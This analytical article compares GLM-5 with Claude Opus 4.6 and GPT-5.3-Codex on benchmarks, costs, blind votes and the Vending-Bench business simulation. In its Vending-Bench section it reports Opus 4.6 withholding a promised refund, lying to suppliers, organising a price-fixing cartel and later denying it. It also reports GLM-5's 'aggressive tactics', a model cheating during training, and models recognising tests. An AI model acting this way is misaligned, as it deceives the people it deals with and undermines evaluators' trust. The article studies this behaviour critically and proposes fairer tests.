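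The remaining evidence is thin. DuelLab's *Model leaderboard*, a little-known automated contest between models' entries, gives Opus 4.6 an average score of 68.9, GLM-5 66.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex 65.4. But individual entries scored from 28 to 89 for GLM-5 and from 0 to 100 for Opus 4.6, so the averages are weak grounds for ranking the models. METR, a nonprofit that estimates how long a task AI models can complete, would have been a more useful source. The update list in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which runs to May, includes Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both added on 20 February, but not GLM-5. METR warns that it has limited capacity and skips some releases, so the omission does not reflect a judgement on GLM-5.

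### What the work cost

A low price per token was one of GLM-5's main attractions, but the model used a lot of tokens. It produced about 110 million output tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, fewer than GLM-4.7's 170 million but nearly twice the 58 million that The Decoder reported for Opus 4.6. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5 (Reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* calls the model "very verbose" compared with an average of 15 million for large open-weight models. That comparison is a little unfair, because the average includes models that do not reason before answering.

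The whole index cost $547 to run with GLM-5 and $2,486 with Opus 4.6, about 4.5 times as much. By list price, Opus 4.6 is five times as expensive for input and almost eight times as expensive for output, so GLM-5 lost some of its advantage by writing more. It lost much more of it on the coding tests:

| Average per task | GLM-5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI, SWE-bench Verified: tokens | 1.48 million | 1.20 million | 0.85 million |
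| Vals AI, SWE-bench Verified: cost | $0.45 | $1.22 | $0.46 |
| SWE-rebench, February: tokens | 2.22 million | 1.30 million | 0.68 million |
| SWE-rebench, February: cost | $0.76 | $1.12 | $0.40 |

On SWE-rebench, Opus 4.6 cost only about one and a half times as much as GLM-5, partly because it benefited more from caching. A model working through a long task rereads the same text at every step, and providers charge less for text that their servers have recently processed. That discount applied to 93% of the tokens for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GLM-5.

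GLM-5 had no clear price advantage over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI charged $1.75 per million input tokens and $14 per million output tokens, well above Z.ai's prices, but its model needed far fewer tokens. In Vals AI's test, the two models cost almost the same per task, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved more tasks. In SWE-rebench's test, GPT-5.3-Codex cost about half as much as GLM-5 and solved slightly fewer tasks, although at its highest reasoning setting it cost $0.89 per task, more than GLM-5. Early coverage compared GLM-5's price with that of Opus 4.6, the comparison that favored GLM-5 most. Customers could still save money by choosing a cheaper host, such as DeepInfra, which charged 20% less than Z.ai when GLM-5 came out.

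### How a 50 became a 28

Artificial Analysis's release page for GLM-5 lists an Intelligence Index of 28, or 22 with reasoning off. The score is lower than in the February coverage because Artificial Analysis has since replaced most of the tests.

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1, which replaced the telephone-support test, on which GLM-5 had scored 98%, with a banking version and dropped IFBench. It also gave accuracy on AA-Omniscience twice the weight of avoiding hallucinations, which did not help GLM-5, whose strength was declining to answer. In early August, *G9v3-39A5B vs. GLM-5 (Reasoning)*, a comparison page on the company's site, listed GLM-5 at 40. Version 4.3, released in September, added a harder command-line test (Terminal-Bench 4.0) and a new test of automating office software.

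The 28 comes from version 4.3.2, which keeps only a few of the February tests and drops GPQA Diamond. One of the newer tests, GDP.pdf, asks questions about long professional documents. Models that can read images get pictures of the pages as well as the text, while GLM-5 would get only the text.

Both the 40 and the 28 are estimates, so they are less reliable than the original 50. Artificial Analysis marks them with an asterisk and describes the independent evaluation as "forthcoming". Even the two leaders on version 4.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored only 53. In September, *GLM-5.3 (max) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* gave Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic had released in June, a score of 32, just four points above the estimate for GLM-5. Artificial Analysis puts the median for open-weight models of similar size at 19.

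GLM-5 has nevertheless fallen behind newer models, even on the same tests. In February it was three points behind the leading model on version 4.0 of the index. By 31 May it was eleven points behind Claude Opus 4.8, which had reached 61, according to LMLearning's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a Chinese site that copied the rankings. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company that made Kimi K2.5, had 54. On the newer version of the index, Z.ai's later model GLM-5.3 scores 45, compared with an estimated 28 for GLM-5.

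Artificial Analysis has since updated its index to version 5.0.1. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index now has nine tests, none of which is the same as in February. Those with familiar names, such as Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt, are now harder selections or revised editions.

GLM-5 now ranks 58th of 88 entries on Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, with the same 71.4%. Claude Opus 5 leads with 97.0%, and GLM-5.3 has 95.4%. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because the top scores have little room left to rise.

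## Blind comparisons by users and graders

Most of the tests so far have right answers, but many requests to a model don't, so someone has to judge which of two answers is better. A famous name can easily sway that judgement, so the fairest comparisons hide the models' names. In three trials of GLM-5, the users, voters or graders did not know which model they were using or judging, although the first was a much weaker test than Z.ai made it out to be.

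### Pony Alpha

On 6 February, five days before GLM-5's official release, OpenRouter began offering a free model called Pony Alpha without saying who had made it. Kilo, a coding tool that also offered it, warned customers that the provider would log their prompts and the model's answers and might use them to improve the model.

Pony Alpha processed more than 40 billion tokens on its first day, according to Labonne. Forty billion tokens would cover only about 18,000 tasks at the rate GLM-5 used them on SWE-rebench in February, which was 2.22 million per task. The model was also free, so people used it out of curiosity and to save money as well as because they were satisfied with it.

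People soon began guessing who had made the anonymous model. The GLM-5 Team reports a preliminary count in which 25% guessed Claude Sonnet 5, 20% DeepSeek, 10% xAI's Grok and the rest GLM-5. The team does not say how many guesses it counted or where it found them. It writes that the trial allowed it to "transcend geopolitical biases" and ended doubts about whether Chinese models could compete with the best.

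Its own count does little to support that. "The rest", who guessed GLM-5, come to 45%, which makes it the most common guess. Another 20% guessed DeepSeek, so about two thirds of the guessers thought Pony Alpha was a Chinese model.

At most, the wrong guesses show that some users found Pony Alpha's answers good enough to have come from a leading American company. They don't show that GLM-5 was as good as Claude. Nobody could have compared Pony Alpha with Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic did not release until June. Many people were probably just working out which company had a release due. *Identifying Pony Alpha* (2026), a developer's blog post from 8 February, starts by calling Anthropic and OpenAI unlikely because both had just released something, and GLM-5 likely because people expected it that month.

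In the blog post, the developer then tried to identify Pony Alpha by its tokenizer, the part of a language model that cuts text into tokens. Companies tend to keep the same tokenizer for years. OpenRouter reports how many tokens each request used, so the developer sent Pony Alpha 17 short strings, subtracted the tokens that came from hidden instructions, and compared the counts with those from four public tokenizers. The tokenizer from Z.ai's older GLM-4 matched on 16 of the 17 strings, and the next best, from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, matched on 11. Pony Alpha and GLM-4 both cut a 15-digit number into nine tokens, while Qwen 2.5 used 15 and the other two used five. The only mismatch with GLM-4 was a row of emoji, which the developer attributed to a small update.

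A tokenizer identifies only a family of models, so the test could not rule out a "GLM-4.8". Labonne reports two other clues: the model called itself GLM in response to certain prompts, and some people noticed that 2026 was the Year of the Horse. On 10 February Taibo's *Insiders* (2026) cited informed sources who said it was GLM-5, and Z.ai confirmed this the next day. By then, anyone who had followed the discussion had a good idea of what they were using, so the trial was only partly blind.

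### How votes become a score

Arena, the voting site formerly called LMArena, makes a proper comparison because its visitors vote without knowing which two models they are comparing. The site combines a very large number of these votes, across many pairs of models, into one ranking.

It does this with a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a single number for its strength. The method assumes that if A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, A will win with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*). A computer then searches for the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. Arena converts them to the scale of the Elo system from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength. For a model that is *d* points behind its opponent, this gives:

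expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

Two models with the same score should each win half the votes. A model 100 points behind should win 36%, and one 200 points behind should win 24%.

Chess federations traditionally update Elo scores after each game or tournament, so the result can depend on the order of play. *Ranking Unraveled*, a paper on ranking language models, lists inconsistent rankings among the problems with using Elo for this. Arena avoids this dependence on order by fitting all the votes at once.

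A score is meaningful only relative to other scores on the same leaderboard, so GLM-5's scores of 1452 for text and 1449 for code don't show that it is equally good at both. The expected win rate is a prediction, so the formula would give one for GLM-5 against Opus 4.6 even if no visitor had ever compared the two directly, because both have been compared with many of the same models.

### GLM-5 on Arena

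Arena added GLM-5 to its text leaderboard on release day. Its announcement, reproduced in TestingCatalog's *Z.AI launched GLM-5, new open-source model on chat and APIs* (2026), ranked the model 11th overall with 1452 points and first among open models, and described it as on par with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-high. In its technical report, Z.ai compares GLM-5 with stronger models, calling it "overall on par" with Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on Arena's text and code leaderboards.

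Opus 4.6 was well ahead of GLM-5 in Arena's text ranking. In Arena's monthly review, *March 2026* (2026), the Opus 4.6 models "remained on top". Codesota, which republishes Arena's figures, listed Opus 4.6 at 1502 in March in *The Arena Ledger* (2026) and GLM-5 at 1455 in *Best Open-Weight Models* (2026). A gap of 47 points means that GLM-5 would win about 43% of votes between the two. An AI-written analysis by MiroMind (2026) puts Opus 4.6 at up to 1506, which is 54 points above GLM-5's original 1452 and would give GLM-5 a win rate of 42%.

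A visitor who compared the two models on an ordinary request would prefer GLM-5's answer about four times in ten. That gap is clear over thousands of votes, but a single user might not notice it for some time.

GLM-5 did worse on Code Arena, where visitors ask for websites and web apps. In February it ranked sixth overall with a score of 1449, while Opus 4.6 scored 1567, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. At that 118-point gap, GLM-5 would win only 34% of votes between the two. Codesota's March scores, 1445 and 1548, give 36%.

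One likely reason for the difference is that many requests on the text leaderboard are easy. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site's "hard" category covered about a third of all prompts in November 2025, and its "expert" category only 5.5%. When two models both answer an easy question well, the vote depends on taste or chance, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. A web app gives visitors more to judge, since they can click the buttons and see whether they work.

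GLM-5 was also first among open models on Code Arena, but this means very little. It was only two points ahead of Kimi K2.5 (1447), so voters were about equally likely to prefer either model. They also only slightly preferred GLM-5 to its predecessor, GLM-4.7, although Z.ai had doubled the model's size and advertised it above all for programming. GLM-5 led GLM-4.7 by 11 points for text at launch and 6 points for code in March, which correspond to win rates of 52% and 51%.

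GPT-5.3-Codex, which had no API yet, was not in the February vote. Arena added it to the code leaderboard on 12 March, a month after GLM-5, and ran it in OpenAI's Codex harness. On the same day, Arena also added GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had already released.

### What voters can and can't judge

Votes show which answer people liked, and people often like a wrong answer. Someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer will struggle to spot mistakes in the response. This could have hurt GLM-5, which Artificial Analysis found to be unusually willing to decline questions, because voters may well prefer a confident invented answer to an honest "I don't know".

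People also tend to favour long, neatly formatted answers. Arena can correct for such effects by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model that estimate how many votes an answer gains from its style, then removing that advantage from the language model's score. The correction only works for the features Arena measures.

In March, Arena began turning a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons halfway through. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and also models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrected for both biases in May. Neither finding applies to GLM-5's February scores, which predate the experiment, but the second matters for blind tests in general because hiding a model's name does not hide everything that makes it familiar.

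Anonymity can also fail when an answer reveals which model wrote it. Arena filters out votes on such answers, along with votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

GLM-5 had an Arena score on the day it came out, so Arena had probably collected many of the votes before the release. The site labels such scores preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes barely changed GLM-5's score, which was 1455 in March, three points higher than at launch. But its rank fell from 11th to 21st because other models had moved above it.

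### Office work, graded by a machine

Arena's visitors mostly judge what they can take in quickly. GDPval-AA, one of the ten tests in the Intelligence Index, compares larger pieces of work. Its 220 tasks, which OpenAI developed with professionals from 44 occupations, usually require a file such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. In one example, the model plays a department supervisor in an electronics shop and has to make a daily task list with space for staff to initial each finished job and for a manager to sign off.

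Artificial Analysis runs each model in Stirrup, its own open-source harness, with a command line and web access. A grader then compares two models' outputs for the same task without seeing the models' names, and picks a winner or declares a tie. In February the grader was a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis converts the results into Elo scores the same way Arena converts its votes. *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) equates a lead of nearly 150 points with a win rate of about 70%, which matches the Elo formula.

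Artificial Analysis reported that GLM-5 scored 1412 on GDPval-AA at launch. GPT-5.3-Codex was again missing from the comparison. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, as archived on 6 March, includes a score for GPT-5.3-Codex and lists GLM-5 at 1413, with a margin of error of about 30 points either way.

| Model, at its highest listed reasoning setting | Score on 6 March | GLM-5's expected win rate against it |
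|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1606 | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1462 | 43% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1459 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1400 | 52% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1289 | 67% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1207 | 77% |

Opus 4.6 would beat GLM-5 three times out of four, a much wider gap than on either of Arena's leaderboards. Even with reasoning off, Opus 4.6 scored 1579. GPT-5.3-Codex was only 46 points ahead of GLM-5, and their margins of error overlap, so their order is uncertain. OpenAI built GPT-5.3-Codex mainly for programming, and it did no better than the older GPT-5.2 in office work.

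Z.ai's technical report describes GLM-5 as better than Opus 4.5 on this test and "second only to GPT-5.2". GLM-5's lead over Opus 4.5 is nine points, far less than the margin of error, and it ranks second only because the report's table leaves out Opus 4.6.

GLM-5 does better against GLM-4.7, which it would beat 77% of the time on GDPval-AA, although Arena's voters could hardly tell the two apart. GDPval-AA tasks are long and require tools, and Z.ai says it trained GLM-5 for that kind of work, so the model may really have improved much more on such tasks than in conversation.

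Better presentation might also explain part of GLM-5's results in blind comparisons, since a grader who likes a professional layout would favor its work even if the contents were no better. Z.ai trained GLM-5 to make attractive slides, rewarding qualities such as spacing, typography and balanced pages. In the company's own evaluation, people preferred its slides to GLM-4.5's 67.5% of the time. The model also learned some ways to cheat during training, such as cutting off text that was too long for the page, but Z.ai says it closed these loopholes.

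The appearance of its work probably helped Opus 4.6 as well. Artificial Analysis praised it for a colour-coded video production schedule where GPT-5.2 had made a plain table, and noted that it often used an image viewer to inspect and improve its work. GLM-5 can't do that because it can't see images. This disadvantage matters outside the test too, since a client would also notice a chart that runs off the page, but it means the 193-point gap doesn't only reflect how well each model understood the task.

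An AI grader may also favour models from its own family. There is no obvious sign of that here, since Gemini 3 Pro's own entry scored 1201, more than 200 points below GLM-5. Such a bias would also not directly explain the order of GLM-5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, because none of them is a Google model. Artificial Analysis has since replaced the single grader with a panel. In its description of a similar test, the company says that using three judges reduces bias towards models from a judge's own family.

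GDPval-AA also has no pass mark, so its win rates don't show whether the work was usable. GLM-5 could lose three out of four comparisons with documents that an employer would accept, or beat Kimi K2.5 with documents that nobody should send out.

Current scores on the test can't be compared with GLM-5's 1412 because they use a different scale. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* fixes its scale by setting a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600, whereas the March leaderboard had GPT-5.1 without reasoning at exactly 1000. Claude Opus 5.5 now leads with 1866, but that score doesn't show how it compares with GLM-5.

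## A simulated business and what its builders saw in the traces

Most of the tests described so far give a model one task at a time. Andon Labs built its vending machine simulation, Vending-Bench, to test whether a model could keep making sensible decisions over thousands of steps. The test produces a score in dollars and a very long trace. Andon Labs has commented on the traces of both GLM-5 and Opus 4.6, though in far more detail for Opus 4.6.

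### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs tested GLM-5 on the second version, Vending-Bench 2. The model starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee and goes bankrupt after ten missed payments. It has to find suppliers online, bargain with them by email, stock the vending machine and set prices. Sales depend on the day, the season, the weather and the price. The score is the money in the model's account after a simulated year.

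According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version added problems that real businesses face, such as suppliers who try to cheat, late or missing deliveries, and customers who want refunds. The model gets no human help. Its instructions tell it to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance, which matters for judging its behaviour.

A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an AI-written summary of Andon Labs' page. The model can see only about 69,000 tokens at a time. The harness cuts older text, so the model has to keep notes to retain earlier information, such as which suppliers were honest. This limit should also have removed any advantage Opus 4.6 might have had from its larger context window.

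Andon Labs runs each model five times and publishes the average. It also estimates that a person with a good strategy would earn about $63,000 by studying sales for 60 days and then making $206 a day. No person earned that money in the simulation, although some accounts call the estimate a "human baseline".

### What GLM-5 earned

Z.ai advertised GLM-5's result at launch, but Andon Labs ran the test, as The Decoder reported. The result is therefore one of the few figures in Z.ai's table that came from outside the company.

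| Model | Average final balance | Share of the $63,000 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | 13% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | $5,940 | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $4,967 | 8% |
| GLM-5 | $4,432 | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | $1,198 | 2% |

The figure for GPT-5.3-Codex is the least certain. It comes from the AI-written summary, which describes a leaderboard from some time after GLM-5's release.

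GLM-5 finished with almost four times as much money as Kimi K2.5, the model *GLM-5 Scales Up* compares it with. That is a much clearer lead than it had on the Intelligence Index or Code Arena. GLM-5 also beat GPT-5.2, which had scored slightly higher on the index.

The Decoder wrote that GLM-5 came "within striking distance" of Opus 4.5. The gap was $535, and each figure is an average of five runs, so GLM-5 would have caught up if one run had finished with about $2,700 more. The Decoder also reported that researchers found every model had runs that derailed in the original Vending-Bench. In one, a Claude model wrongly decided it had to close the business and tried to contact the FBI.

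One bad run can't explain the gap between GLM-5 and Opus 4.6, whose score was already public when GLM-5 came out. Even if one of GLM-5's five runs had ended with $0, the other four would have averaged only $5,540.

Some of that gap may have come from how much GLM-5 writes. Output tokens cost $100 per million according to the instructions, and a run uses 60 to 100 million of them according to the summary. If both numbers are right, a model's output costs $6,000 to $10,000 a year, more than most models had left at the end. The $3,585 gap between GLM-5 and Opus 4.6 is the price of about 36 million output tokens. GLM-5 used nearly twice as many output tokens as Opus 4.6 on the Intelligence Index, so a similar ratio here could have cost it a lot. Without token counts for its five runs, this remains a guess.

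The company that hosts an open-weight model can also affect its score. AIgazine reported that Kimi K2 Thinking did better on the original Vending-Bench when Andon Labs reran it through its developer's own API than it had through another provider. The large gap between GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, both open-weight models, could therefore partly reflect how well each host had set up its model.

Z.ai's later models earned more. GLM-5.1 reached $5,634, according to figures SemiAnalysis copied from the model card. A chart from a 2026 conference talk, which AI Engineer (2026) reproduces, shows GLM-5.2 finishing second to Claude Opus 4.7.

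### "A paperclip maximizer"

The best-known comment on GLM-5's behaviour came from Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, who posted it on X around the time of the release. VentureBeat quoted it in its launch article. After hours of reading GLM-5's traces, Petersson called the model incredibly effective but "far less situationally aware". He wrote that it reached its goals through aggressive tactics but did not reason about its situation or use its experience. He found this scary and said this was how you get a "paperclip maximizer".

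The paperclip maximizer is an extremely capable AI in a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and nothing in that goal gives it a reason to stop, so it turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people.

Petersson's post doesn't name the model he was comparing GLM-5 with, though Opus 4.6 is the obvious candidate, since Andon Labs had published its account of that model a few days earlier. He also doesn't say where the traces came from, presumably Vending-Bench, or describe any of the aggressive tactics. They might have been lies to suppliers, or just the hard bargaining that the test calls for.

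"Situational awareness" is also ambiguous. Researchers usually mean a model's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in, including whether somebody is testing it. But Petersson's complaint that GLM-5 failed to use its experience sounds more like a point about business sense, the kind a shopkeeper lacks if he keeps going back to a supplier who cheated him.

The comparison with the paperclip maximizer also fits less well than it seems to. Bostrom's imaginary AI is dangerous partly because it understands its situation very well, including that people might switch it off. Petersson seems to have had in mind a model that pursues its goal single-mindedly, without taking its wider situation into account. That is a reasonable worry about a model that people will use for long unsupervised jobs, but on Andon Labs' own evidence, it applies at least as well to Opus 4.6.

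### How Opus 4.6 made its money

In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Andon Labs says that the best models no longer struggle to stay coherent for a year, and that Opus 4.6 stood out for negotiating, setting prices and building a good network of suppliers. Opus 4.6 was also the first model the company had seen use its memory intelligently, by checking its notes to see which suppliers had been good. This is close to the opposite of what Petersson wrote about GLM-5.

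The company was less happy about the methods. In a passage quoted by Inc., it wrote that Opus 4.6 "took concerning actions more often than prior models". The model promised one customer a $3.50 refund, then reconsidered and kept the money. Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models, reproduces more of the company's account, including the model's review of the year, which listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars.

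It also lied to suppliers. It told one that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier, though it had been buying from competitors. It got a 40% discount, then placed only one more order there. It also claimed to have quotes of 50 to 80 cents a unit for chips, but no such quotes appeared in the simulation's data.

The collusion happened in Vending-Bench Arena, a version in which several models run competing machines at the same location. Opus 4.6 persuaded all three of its rivals to join a price-fixing cartel. The price of bottled water rose to $3, and according to Futurism the model wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" It also steered competitors towards expensive suppliers, and several simulated months later it denied having done so. It sold chocolate bars at a large markup to a competitor that badly needed stock.

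*Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, conflates the two versions of the test. It says Opus 4.6 reached its $8,017 partly by trying to coordinate prices with competitors. That score comes from the single-player version, so price coordination can't have contributed to it.

Opus 4.6's lies to customers and suppliers may have contributed to its lead over GLM-5, but it is hard to say how much. By its own estimate, it left "hundreds of dollars" in refunds unpaid, which would account for only a small part of the lead. A 40% discount from one supplier could be worth more, but Opus 4.6 then bought from that supplier only once.

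Andon Labs' later report, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave up most of these practices, apart from some price-fixing, and also earned less. Giving up dishonest practices may have lowered its earnings, but the company noticed another possible reason. At its highest setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so the harness had to condense its memory more than twice as often, and the model may have forgotten more as a result.

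### Judging both by one standard

The published evidence doesn't support ranking GLM-5 as the reckless model and Opus 4.6 as the clever one with some bad habits, though the two accounts could suggest it. The account of Opus 4.6 describes specific lies with amounts attached, while the account of GLM-5 is a short summary by one reader, with no examples. Lying to a supplier should count against either model, but no published example shows whether GLM-5 did it. The lack of examples isn't evidence that GLM-5 was honest, because Andon Labs did not publish a comparable account of its behaviour.

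Petersson helped build the simulation and has seen many models play it, so his opinion about when one behaves unusually still carries some weight. Andon Labs seems unlikely to favour Anthropic's models, given its harsh account of Opus 4.6, although the two companies have worked together on Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a real shop and lost money. The bigger problem is that nobody outside Andon Labs can check Petersson's impression of GLM-5 against the traces.

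The difference in awareness, if it is real, could also count for or against Opus 4.6. Sky News reported that the model worked out it was in a simulation. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at the University of Cambridge, told the broadcaster that this is now common, and that models have a good grasp of what they are and when they are being trained or tested. A model that knows the customer is imaginary has some excuse for keeping his $3.50, but the simulation can't show whether it would treat a real customer better.

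If GLM-5 never considered whether the business was real, its conduct in the simulation would be harder to excuse and a better guide to how it would run a real shop. That would be worrying if its aggressive tactics included fraud. But the model would also be easier to test, because a model that doesn't think about its situation is less likely to recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, which is something evaluators worry about.

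Both models were also following instructions. It isn't very surprising that a model bluffs when told to do whatever it takes in what looks like a game, and people generally accept bluffing in games such as poker. But companies that give employees aggressive sales targets still expect them to know, without being told, that they may not invent refunds or fix prices. A model that needs to be told this every time is risky to leave in charge of a business. That criticism clearly applies to Opus 4.6, and it may apply to GLM-5, depending on its tactics.

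### What a systematic test would need

A fair comparison would start by fixing a written list of behaviours before anyone reads a trace. Each would be specific enough for two people to agree on, such as "tells a customer that it has paid a refund when it hasn't", rather than a vague label like "aggressive". At least two readers would then mark the same traces without knowing which model produced them, and report how often they agreed.

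To compare counts of misconduct fairly, GLM-5 and Opus 4.6 would need to play the same versions of the game against the same opponents, because opportunities for misconduct vary between games. A model that receives forty refund requests has more chances to cheat than one that receives ten, and a model playing alone has no competitors to form a cartel with.

Five runs per model would be too few. Suppose one model lied to suppliers in all five of its runs and another in two. If the models were equally prone to lying, chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in six.

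Andon Labs has since published some figures that let readers compare models in a way that Petersson's post about GLM-5 does not. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, which it published in June, reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations. In a later test of Claude Opus 5, described in TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, the company counted broken truces and refunds for each model.

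The instructions should vary, too. Some runs could keep the order to do whatever it takes, and others could add that the business must obey the law and deal honestly. If that addition stopped a model from lying, its owner could fix the problem with one sentence, but continued lying would be much more worrying. The readers should also note each time a model wrote that the world might be simulated and check whether it behaved differently afterwards, which would directly test Petersson's claim about awareness.

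Andon Labs could still do all this, since both models remain available.

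## What commentators wrote after trying it

In February 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz published a long review of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had just taken first place on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write programs to solve odd machine-learning problems, with 77.9% to GPT-5.2's 72.2%. Teortaxes, a pseudonymous commentator who follows Chinese AI companies closely, wrote that the gap was growing and that China was now more than a year behind. In his review, Mowshowitz agreed that China's lack of progress on the test was concerning.

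This remark was about Chinese developers in general, so it isn't a verdict on GLM-5. Teortaxes also thought that American companies had begun using AI to improve AI, and so trained their models to be good at machine-learning tasks, while Chinese companies were only starting to build agents as products. The gap on WeirdML may therefore reflect what each side trained for as much as general ability.

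Mowshowitz made a more detailed argument in June, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*. He considered GLM-5.2, then Z.ai's newest model, a large step up even from GLM-5.1, so his findings about it can't be assumed to apply to GLM-5. But much of his reasoning applies to open-weight models in general and can be tested against GLM-5's own results.

### Scores as a ceiling

Mowshowitz treats benchmark scores as "a de facto ceiling" for a model like GLM-5.2. If it scores level with a Claude model, he expects it to be at most as good in use, and probably worse, except in speed and price. Publishing a model's weights doesn't inflate its scores, so something else must explain why such a model would do better on tests than in actual use. He suggests benchmark-targeted training and distillation.

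Benchmark-targeted training should leave a pattern. A developer can prepare a model for a famous coding test, but can't easily prepare it for a test that is obscure, private or a matter of taste. If GLM-5.2 owed much of its success to preparation, it should do worse on tests that are harder to prepare for. Mowshowitz thinks it does. He puts the model at about the level of Claude Opus 4.7 on traditional benchmarks and lower elsewhere, and calls the pattern "somewhat benchmaxxed, but not excessively". These are some of the results he lists, all of them for GLM-5.2:

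| Test | GLM-5.2's result |
|---|---|
| PostTrainBench (improving another model by further training) | 1st, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Vending-Bench 2 | 2nd |
| FrontierSWE (long software projects) | 3rd, between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 |
| Vals AI's overall ranking | 5th |
| LiveBench (a mix of regularly updated questions) | between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 |
| EQ-Bench, long-form creative writing | 8th |
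| WeirdML | 16th |
| Arena, text | 25th |
| You're Absolutely Right (resistance to flattering the user) | a bad score |

The lower rows fit the prediction fairly well. But Mowshowitz doesn't say which tests he counts as easy to target, so the pattern is hard to check. GLM-5.2 ranked highest on long agentic tasks, which aren't obviously easier to train for than a chat leaderboard. The Vending-Bench result surprised him too. Ranks also depend on the number of entries, and he points out that Arena lists many variants of the same models above GLM-5.2, so 25th place sounds worse than it is.

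A simpler possible explanation is that Z.ai concentrated on programming and long agentic tasks and cared less about conversation and creative writing. That would produce much the same ranking without any special preparation for tests. Telling the two explanations apart would require looking at programming work that doesn't resemble a test.

Mowshowitz quotes two users who did something close to this. One, typebulb, informally compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.8 and found GLM-5.2 excellent at puzzle-like programming problems but poor at real ones, where it lacked common sense and failed to follow basic instructions. This is what we would expect if the argument is right, though it is one person's experience.

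The other, who posts as 0.005 Seconds, asks models to build a working JavaScript engine in C, then runs the result against more than 90,000 tests. GLM-5.2 was by far the best open-weight model but came 12th overall. The user said it wrote good code but had trouble deciding what to work on next during a very long job. This looks more like a limit on how long a job the model can manage than a gap between puzzles and real code.

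Others disagreed with Mowshowitz more directly. Teortaxes, who had been so gloomy in February, told him that GLM-5.2 roughly equalled Opus 4.7 "in almost all text-only ways". He called it the first Chinese agent he had seen that could keep working towards a goal for hours. He was startled that it matched Opus 4.8 on CritPt, the test of research-level physics. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, went further, judging it at least as good as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. He praised its nuance, judgement and handling of long texts.

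Teortaxes and Mowshowitz both say GLM-5.2 scores near Opus 4.7, but they disagree about whether those scores carry over to other work. Howard's opinion is harder to reconcile with Mowshowitz's view because it comes from using the model, which should have disappointed Howard if Mowshowitz were right.

Howard praised the model as "not too verbose", but Mowshowitz calls it very token-hungry, and Theo, a developer who posts as t3.gg, complained that it used far more output tokens than its rivals. Howard may have meant the length of the answers, and the other two the reasoning before them.

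Mowshowitz estimated that one could argue GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best public models. He doesn't explain how he reached that range, but Opus 4.6 had come out four months earlier and Opus 4.5 about seven, and LiveBench placed GLM-5.2 between them. He set aside several factors, including the missing features, the weaker generalisation, the distillation and Anthropic's more powerful Mythos models, all of which he believes make the true gap larger.

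Even so, GLM-5.2 undid "a good chunk" of Mowshowitz's belief that the gap between open and closed models was wider than people usually said, and growing. When Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, said the company would have a Mythos-level model within the year, Mowshowitz wrote that he would bet against Z.ai matching Claude Fable 5 by the end of 2026.

### The distillation claim

Mowshowitz states that GLM-5.2 is distilled from Claude, meaning that Z.ai trained it on Claude's outputs. As evidence, he says that the model often calls itself Claude, seems strongly inclined to assume that it is Claude, and writes in a recognisable Claude voice. He notes that people run the model in a harness made for Claude, whose instructions might lead it to adopt the name, but he doubts that this explains most of the behaviour.

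Raven_Lunatic, who gives models long personality interviews, thought GLM-5.2 felt similar to Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, with very wordy, self-analytical reasoning full of expressions of uncertainty. Another user called it a blend of Claude and Google's Gemini.

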